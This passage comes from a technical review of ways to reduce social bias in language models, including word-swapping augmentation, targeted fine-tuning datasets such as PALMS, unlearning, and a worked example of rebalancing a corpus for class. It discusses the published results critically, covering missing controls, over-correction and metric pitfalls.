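| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
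| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| Language understanding | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

FairBERTa did better in 10 of the 14 bias comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The gender results are the most consistent, but some of the improvements are tiny. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 gender pairs, according to Xie and Lukasiewicz's *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), so the fall from 55.0% to 51.5% is a change in nine pairs, and the fall from 52.3% to 51.9% is a change in one. The comparison at 160 gigabytes is also less well controlled, because it uses the original RoBERTa, which another team trained.

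The results on language understanding are clearer. Rewriting the corpus caused no loss of accuracy on average at either size.

Qian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the pretrained models on rewritten task data, which takes much less computation. They measured the effect with the "fairscore", the percentage of a model's answers that change when the rewriting model alters the people in the input. Fine-tuning the larger RoBERTa on rewritten data reduced its fairscore from 4.66% to 3.23%. FairBERTa, fine-tuned the same way, scored 3.19%, so rewriting the whole pretraining corpus made almost no further difference on this measure. The fairscore has the overlap problem described above, because the same rewriting model produced both the training data and the test.

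### Context-aware swapping

Fine-tuning on swapped sentences can make a model worse at ordinary language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context-CDA, a method meant to fix this side effect of CDA. It first swaps the gender words in news commentary, then uses Llama 3 8B to rephrase each sentence with more context. Finally, it discards the 30% of sentences for which the model to be fine-tuned has the highest uncertainty, based on how much the meaning varies across several rephrasings.

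The main test, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless way to complete a sentence. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped completion to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. A third score combines them:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

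| Model | Stereotype score | Language score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

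The main benefit of Context-CDA over ordinary CDA is that it lowers the language score less. For BERT, the score fell by one point with Context-CDA and by 11 with ordinary CDA. The further reduction in bias was small. On CrowS-Pairs, the two methods differed by four sentence pairs for BERT, and ordinary CDA came closer to the unbiased score of 50 for GPT-2.

Ordinary CDA may not have to do so much damage. When Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned BERT with CDA on Wikipedia, its language score went from 84.17 to 84.22, and GPT-2's fell only from 91.01 to 90.24. They trained for two passes through the text, whereas Parihar and colleagues trained for more than 75 rounds. Long training on a narrow corpus could explain much of the damage in Parihar and colleagues' experiment, although GPT-2 also got considerably worse at predicting Wikipedia text in Xie and Lukasiewicz's.

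Parihar and colleagues also didn't fine-tune a model on the unswapped text. This control matters because further training can change a bias score by itself. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) criticise other studies for leaving it out. Görge and colleagues filtered stereotypes from a corpus, balanced its groups with a grammar-aware form of CDA and fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The corpus became more balanced, but the models did not consistently improve on bias tests.

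Swapping during pretraining may work more reliably. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns in pretraining documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. For both model sizes tested, this narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. However, few developers can afford to repeat pretraining.

### False sentences and lost facts

Many words on the swap lists have more than one meaning. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example in which a graduate receives a "Spinster of Science". The paper's own generator, a language model, avoided this error but changed the same person's Bachelor of Nursing to a Master of Nursing, a mistake that is probably harder for a reader to notice.

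The list also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the second pair could be counterproductive, because it treats "manager" as a male word when it now applies to anyone.

Other swaps produce fluent but false sentences. Qian and colleagues' rewriting model turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never existed. The researchers accept such inventions for research but advise against using the method on data for detecting misinformation. Swapping can also make labels wrong. Under some definitions, an attack on women counts as hate speech but the same attack on men doesn't, so the swapped copy shouldn't keep the label "hateful".

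The most serious errors concern facts about discrimination. For example, if the training text states that Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, CDA adds a copy stating that Swiss men could not vote until then. A model trained on both sentences has no basis for favoring the true one. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens every association with a group, including the accurate ones.

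Medical text needs similar care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, swaps gender but excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints. A developer preparing training text could use the same exclusions. The developer could then check that the model still correctly identifies words that are gendered by definition, such as "widow" and "uncle" from the *GKnow* (2026) word list.

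It is unclear how much knowledge a model loses in practice. After Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned BERT on swapped Wikipedia text, the correct answer was among its top ten guesses for 21.43% of questions in one test of facts, down from 28.69%. GPT-2 improved on the same test, from 10.88% to 15.10%. They did not fine-tune a control on unswapped text, so neither change is clearly due to the swapping.

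### More than two groups

Most swap lists contain only pairs of male and female words, which leaves out people who are neither men nor women. PANDA includes them, but in the same category as people whose gender isn't stated, because "they" can refer to either.

With three or more groups, random swapping can also replace two different groups with the same one. In "the synagogue is next to the church", both buildings might become mosques. Xie and Lukasiewicz avoid this by giving each religion in a sentence a different replacement. With three religions on the list and two in the sentence, there are six possible assignments, and the program picks two of the five that differ from the original.

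The results for race and religion were much weaker than for gender. The best method for gender, which trains small added modules and leaves BERT's own weights unchanged, lowered the CrowS-Pairs gender score from 57.25 to 51.68. All four training methods raised BERT's score for religion, from 62.86 to between 65.33 and 83.05. For race, the CrowS-Pairs scores fell, but the StereoSet scores did not improve significantly.

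Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that the word lists are partly to blame. The race list has only six entries, including "black, white, asian" and "africa, america, china". Swapping these words changes details such as the colour of a car or the location of an election far more often than it corrects a stereotype about people.

### Why class has no clean swap

A gender swap usually leaves a believable sentence because men and women can do most of the same things. Swapping class words works less well because class affects what people do and what happens to them. If "the poor family queued at the food bank" becomes "the rich family queued at the food bank", the sentence is grammatical but strange, and the food bank still signals poverty. Swapping occupations causes the same problem, since replacing "cleaner" with "surgeon" can produce a story in which a surgeon mops the ward.

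Class words are ambiguous, which makes them unreliable for swapping as well as for measurement. A program that swaps "poor" and "rich" would change phrases like "poor eyesight" and "rich soil" as well as descriptions of people. Swapping surnames might work in a country like Chile, but surnames can suggest ethnicity as well as class.

Swapping class words gives more plausible sentences when the class marker has little to do with the rest of the text. "A student from a low-income family won the chess tournament" is just as plausible with "high-income". But such sentences make up only a small part of how text portrays class. If poor people appear in a corpus mainly as recipients of charity, swapping puts rich people in that role without giving poor people new ones. Giving poor people new roles would require newly written text.

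## Adding a small targeted dataset to a fine-tuning corpus

Targeted augmentation adds new text to fill the gaps that swapping leaves. It can give a group roles that it never has in the corpus, and it can change whose point of view the text presents. A corpus may mention poor people thousands of times but contain almost nothing from their point of view. If a charity worker narrates every story about a poor family, the swapped copies will have the same narrator.

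### Eighty answers for GPT-3

In the best-known early experiment, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on only 80 questions with written answers (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). They chose eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships, terrorism, and injustice and inequality, and wrote a position on each, drawing on US law and international human rights principles. The position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

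Only 10 of the 80 questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", dealt with topics GPT-3 had handled badly. The other 70 covered ordinary subjects such as San Francisco's housing shortage. A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the model fine-tuned on them gave poorer answers that tended to be more biased.

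Small trials determined the size of the dataset. Punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. This suggests how many examples are needed to teach a format, but changing a stereotype may take a different number.

Any well-written text might improve a model's answers, so the researchers also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. But the test used questions and answers, and only the targeted models were trained on text in that format. A set of ordinary questions with neutral answers would have been a fairer control.

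PALMS also did little to add the perspectives of the groups it discussed. Its answers could teach GPT-3 a position on how to talk about a group, but the writing guidelines ruled out the first person, personal experience and feelings, so no answer was written in the voice of a group member.

### Results by model size

The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 new questions three times. A program called Perspective estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had written it.

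At every size, the targeted model had lower average toxicity and higher ratings than the original. The gap was widest for the largest models. The 175-billion-parameter model was the most toxic of the original models, and its targeted version was the least toxic of all. The largest control model fell in between. The table gives the average ratings for the largest model.

| Topic | Original | Targeted | Gain |
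|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The largest gain was on human characteristics. Two of the five targeted training questions that the researchers published, on beauty and likeability, belong to that topic, so the added text may have helped most on the topics it covered. But 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set, which suggests that the model also generalised.

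The fine-tuning did little damage to other abilities. On 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and knowledge, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original score. The biggest drop was 2.1 points, in six-digit addition.

Developers now fine-tune on far more examples than they did when these results were obtained, and then add further training stages, so 80 answers would probably have a much smaller effect on a current chatbot.

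### The top word for each group

Solaiman and Dennison also looked for changes in the words that GPT-3 associated with gender, religion and race. They generated 800 continuations for each of several prompts, such as "She was very" and "The Black man was very", and found the top descriptive word for each group. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Group | Original | Control | Targeted |
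|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Mom | Lady | Lady |
| Men | Hero | Gentleman | Computer |
| Muslims | Brotherhood | Fastest-growing | Heterosexual |
| Jews | Ashkenazi | Gentiles | Ashkenazi |
| Black people | Combed | Sunglasses | Political |
| White people | Supremacist | Albino | Canadians |

The researchers conclude that the targeted models' words were broadly more neutral. At this size, though, "Mom" and "Supremacist" also disappeared from the control model's results, so their disappearance can't be attributed to the targeted answers. The smallest targeted model's words still included "Terrorism" for Muslims and "Supremacist" for white people.

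One word per group is very little evidence. A model's top word can change while the next fifty stay the same, and "Computer" for men looks like noise. Comparing the full distributions of words would have been more informative. The analysis had no category for class, and only one of the 40 test questions mentioned poor people. That question was about whether poor citizens should be allowed to participate in democracy.

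### Sentences written by ChatGPT

Hiring a writer is slow, so later researchers had language models write the added text. In *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues asked ChatGPT for sentences that contradict stereotypes. In the targeted version, ChatGPT listed terms for groups of one kind, such as religions, then wrote sentences about them. In the general version, it chose the groups itself. Each dataset had 500 sentences. The researchers used the datasets to train small added modules in five older models, leaving the original weights unchanged.

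The researchers compared the results with those of Xie and Lukasiewicz, who had trained similar modules on swapped Wikipedia text. For GPT-2, the targeted sentences lowered the stereotype score by an average of 10.2% on StereoSet and 7.9% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 2.5% and 2.2% for the swapped text, which used about 60 times as much training. For BERT, the targeted sentences gave no average improvement on StereoSet. Results improved when the researchers showed ChatGPT which of its sentences were most and least predictable for BERT and asked it for more.

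The percentage reductions are misleading because the ideal score is 50, not zero. GPT-2's StereoSet score for race fell from 58.90 to 47.35, which Han and colleagues count as a 19.61% reduction. The distance from 50 shrank from 8.90 to 2.65, but the model now gave the anti-stereotyped sentence the higher probability slightly more often than the stereotyped one. By the same formula, a fall to 30 would count as a 49% reduction, even though 30 is much further from 50 than 58.90 is.

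Targeted sentences didn't always reduce bias more than general ones. In the three models other than GPT-2 and BERT, sentences about religion reduced religious bias by an average of only 0.7%, while the general sentences reduced it by 7.2%. Perhaps the models learned to prefer unexpected endings of any kind, which would improve these scores without much changing what the models associate with a religion.

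The sentences also show that contradicting a stereotype adds little to a corpus. In one, a young woman may be the best in her calculus class despite being a cheerleader. This repeats the stereotype while denying it, without giving the cheerleader's perspective. In another, a garbage collector is a specialist in aerodynamics, which gives a working-class person a new role but no story that makes sense of it.

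Newer methods use a language model to write fuller examples, as Parihar and colleagues did with Context-CDA. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Nallapuneni (2025) has a language model write examples for under-represented groups while keeping each example's label. In that experiment, a plain swap cut a classifier's gender gap from 7.2% to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point. This left little bias for LGSA to remove, so a harder task would test it better.

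### Augmentation compared with unlearning

A developer can also train a model to forget stereotypes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, introduced BiasUnlearn, which makes stereotyped sentences less probable and anti-stereotyped ones more probable while keeping the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original. If a bias score drops below 50, the program swaps the two sets of sentences so that the bias doesn't reverse.

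The researchers compared it with four other methods on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The method they call CDA fine-tunes the model on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, so it is closer to targeted augmentation than to word swapping. Self-Debias and CAFIE adjust the model's word probabilities as it generates text, and BiasEdit changes selected weights. The table shows the published results averaged over the four models. The first two columns of figures give the distance from the ideal score of 50, and the last gives the change in the language score, which measures the model's preference for meaningful text.

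| Method | StereoSet distance | CrowS-Pairs distance | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.0 | 14.0 | – |
| Augmentation | 3.6 | 9.7 | +3.1 |
| Self-Debias | 8.1 | 6.6 | −18.8 |
| CAFIE | 12.6 | 4.3 | −4.2 |
| BiasEdit | 4.2 | 3.6 | −11.3 |
| BiasUnlearn | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Augmentation came second on StereoSet, the source of its training sentences, and last of the five on CrowS-Pairs. For GPT-2 Large, it left the religion score on CrowS-Pairs unchanged at 71.43. For Llama 3, the gender score fell from 60.31 to 40.08, almost as far from 50 on the other side. Language scores rose, but Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the dataset.

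Unlearning was clearly the better method on these tests, but the tests only compare the probabilities of paired sentences. Making two sentences equally probable doesn't give a model anything new to write about a group, so the comparison doesn't show which method would produce more varied characters in stories.

### Rebalancing a corpus step by step

Suppose a fine-tuning corpus has 20,000 texts, and 500 of them have a poor main character. All 500 characters are receiving aid, for example at a food bank or a free clinic. A developer could correct this in six steps.

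1. **Count who appears, in what role and who speaks.** Readers label each character's group and role, and note who tells the story. In 450 of the 500 texts, a volunteer, official or journalist does all the talking. The poor person narrates or is quoted in only 50, or 10%. For better-off characters, the figure is 60%.
2. **Find the thin combinations.** The corpus has no poor character who runs a business, repairs a car, argues with a landlord or explains something to an expert. The developer should also check gender and race within each role, so that the new text doesn't make every poor parent a woman.
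3. **Write or generate the missing text.** If the target is for aid to feature in 25% of the texts about poor people, the developer needs 500/0.25 − 500 = 1,500 new texts without it. To reach 60% with a voice of their own, 1,150 of the new texts must let the poor person speak. Some could be questions from users, such as how to feed four people on £20, with answers that treat the person asking as competent.
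4. **Check it with the people concerned.** People who live on low incomes should be paid to review the texts, reject false details and write some of their own. They may notice a different stereotype, such as poor characters who are all noble or exceptionally gifted.
5. **Fine-tune the model and a control.** The control gets the original corpus plus 1,500 texts of the same length and style on other subjects. Otherwise, the developer can't separate the effect of the new roles from the effect of more training.
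6. **Retest with a different measure.** Both models write stories from prompts that resemble none of the new texts, and readers who don't know which model wrote them label the roles and speakers. If poor characters receive aid in 70% of the new model's stories and 72% of the control's, the repair has failed, however balanced the corpus looks. The developer should also test other groups, practical decisions and general ability.

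As a side effect, the third step raises the share of texts with a poor main character from 2.5% of the corpus to 9.3%, which the developer may or may not want. Replacing 375 of the aid stories would reach the 25% target without changing the total, but it would remove useful information about how people get help.

This procedure combines the parts of the experiments above that seem most reliable, but none of those experiments tested it on class bias, so a developer should treat the first attempt as an experiment.

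### Who decides the right balance

Someone has to choose the 25%, and corpus counts cannot justify that choice. It is another reference distribution, with the same difficulties as the ones used to judge news and stories. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect a US point of view and that one position for a large population can marginalise minorities within it. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that the values and experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators affect the result, and that the process is expensive. In PALMS, 74% of the evaluators were white and 6% were Black. The researchers reported the evaluators' gender, race and age, but not their income.

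The usual reply is that leaving the corpus alone also sets a balance, chosen by whoever wrote and filtered the text. As Solaiman and Dennison put it, "lack of a position is still a position." This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't give a developer the authority to choose for everyone. If developers published the target, the counts before and after, and the reviewers' backgrounds, other people could at least object to specific choices.

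### Stereotypes in generated text

If a developer uses a language model to write the added text, that text may contain the stereotypes the developer wants to remove. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models invented workers in 41 occupations. Compared with the US workforce, they produced too few white and Black workers and too many Hispanic and Asian ones. The share of housekeepers who were Hispanic was about 48 percentage points too high. A developer who used such text to add Hispanic characters to a corpus would often be adding them as housekeepers.

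*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of training a model on its own writing. The researchers mixed real professional biographies with ones generated by Llama 3.1 8B, which made up as much as half of the total, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Most of the generation prompts were deliberately biased, but with the one neutral version, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in most professions, including software engineering. Yet when the researchers repeated the process over several rounds, the salaries the model recommended rose for men and fell for women.

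Counting the people from each group in the generated text would therefore have missed the problem. The content of the biographies may explain the result, or the model may have become worse more generally, since its accuracy at identifying professions also fell for everyone. In a larger experiment, GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction, recommending higher salaries for women and lower ones for men.

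Li and colleagues tried three remedies: labelling the generated text as possibly biased, masking words that identify groups, and training the model to treat generated and real text more alike. Each worked in some conditions but not all, so human review is still necessary. It should cover what characters do and say as well as how many there are. The study did not test for socioeconomic bias.

### Over-correction after fine-tuning

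Fine-tuning can also push a model past the target. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women were typically the main characters in 65% to more than 80% of the stories, a higher share than either an equal split or the US workforce would give. But when the occupations were ranked from most female to most male, the order still followed people's stereotypes. The rank correlation with stereotype ratings was between 0.46 and 0.74, and for every model it was higher than the correlation with the real workforce.

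Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning caused the excess, because the older GPT-2 XL made 82% of its characters men. But the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) provide better evidence in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, because they followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through training. The odds that it made a worker of unstated gender a woman rose to 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after training on tasks that a program can check. If the pretrained model had made half of these workers women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

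The first increase may be partly due to a change of prompt, since the pretrained model had to continue a text while the later versions followed an instruction. That change can't explain the later increases.

The cause doesn't seem to be a simple surplus of women in the fine-tuning corpus. Its 2.1 million examples contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations in the study appear there mainly with men. This is another reason to judge a rebalanced corpus by the model trained on it.

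Stories about women also became more common without becoming much more varied. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, each later stage of training made the content of stories about men more diverse, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations after instruction tuning and not significant after the other two stages. A developer who adds texts about poor people could likewise get many more poor characters who all lead similar lives.

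The best safeguard is to set a target for each role in advance, test the model during training and stop when it reaches the targets. An average over all roles isn't enough, because too many women in some roles can offset too few in others.

### Transfer to other groups and tasks

Correcting bias against one group can help or harm another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models, each time targeting race, religion, gender or profession. The combined score for bias and language ability improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases on the targeted category, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases on the other categories. None of the four methods adds training text, so these rates may not apply to augmentation. The religion scores are also based on only 78 examples.

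*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern with another method. Debiasing small models for gender and race also improved their scores for religion, nationality and socioeconomic status. This is a rare result on class, but the scores measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. The audits of longer text showed that such scores are a poor guide to what a model writes, so a model could pass this test and still stereotype every poor character in its stories.
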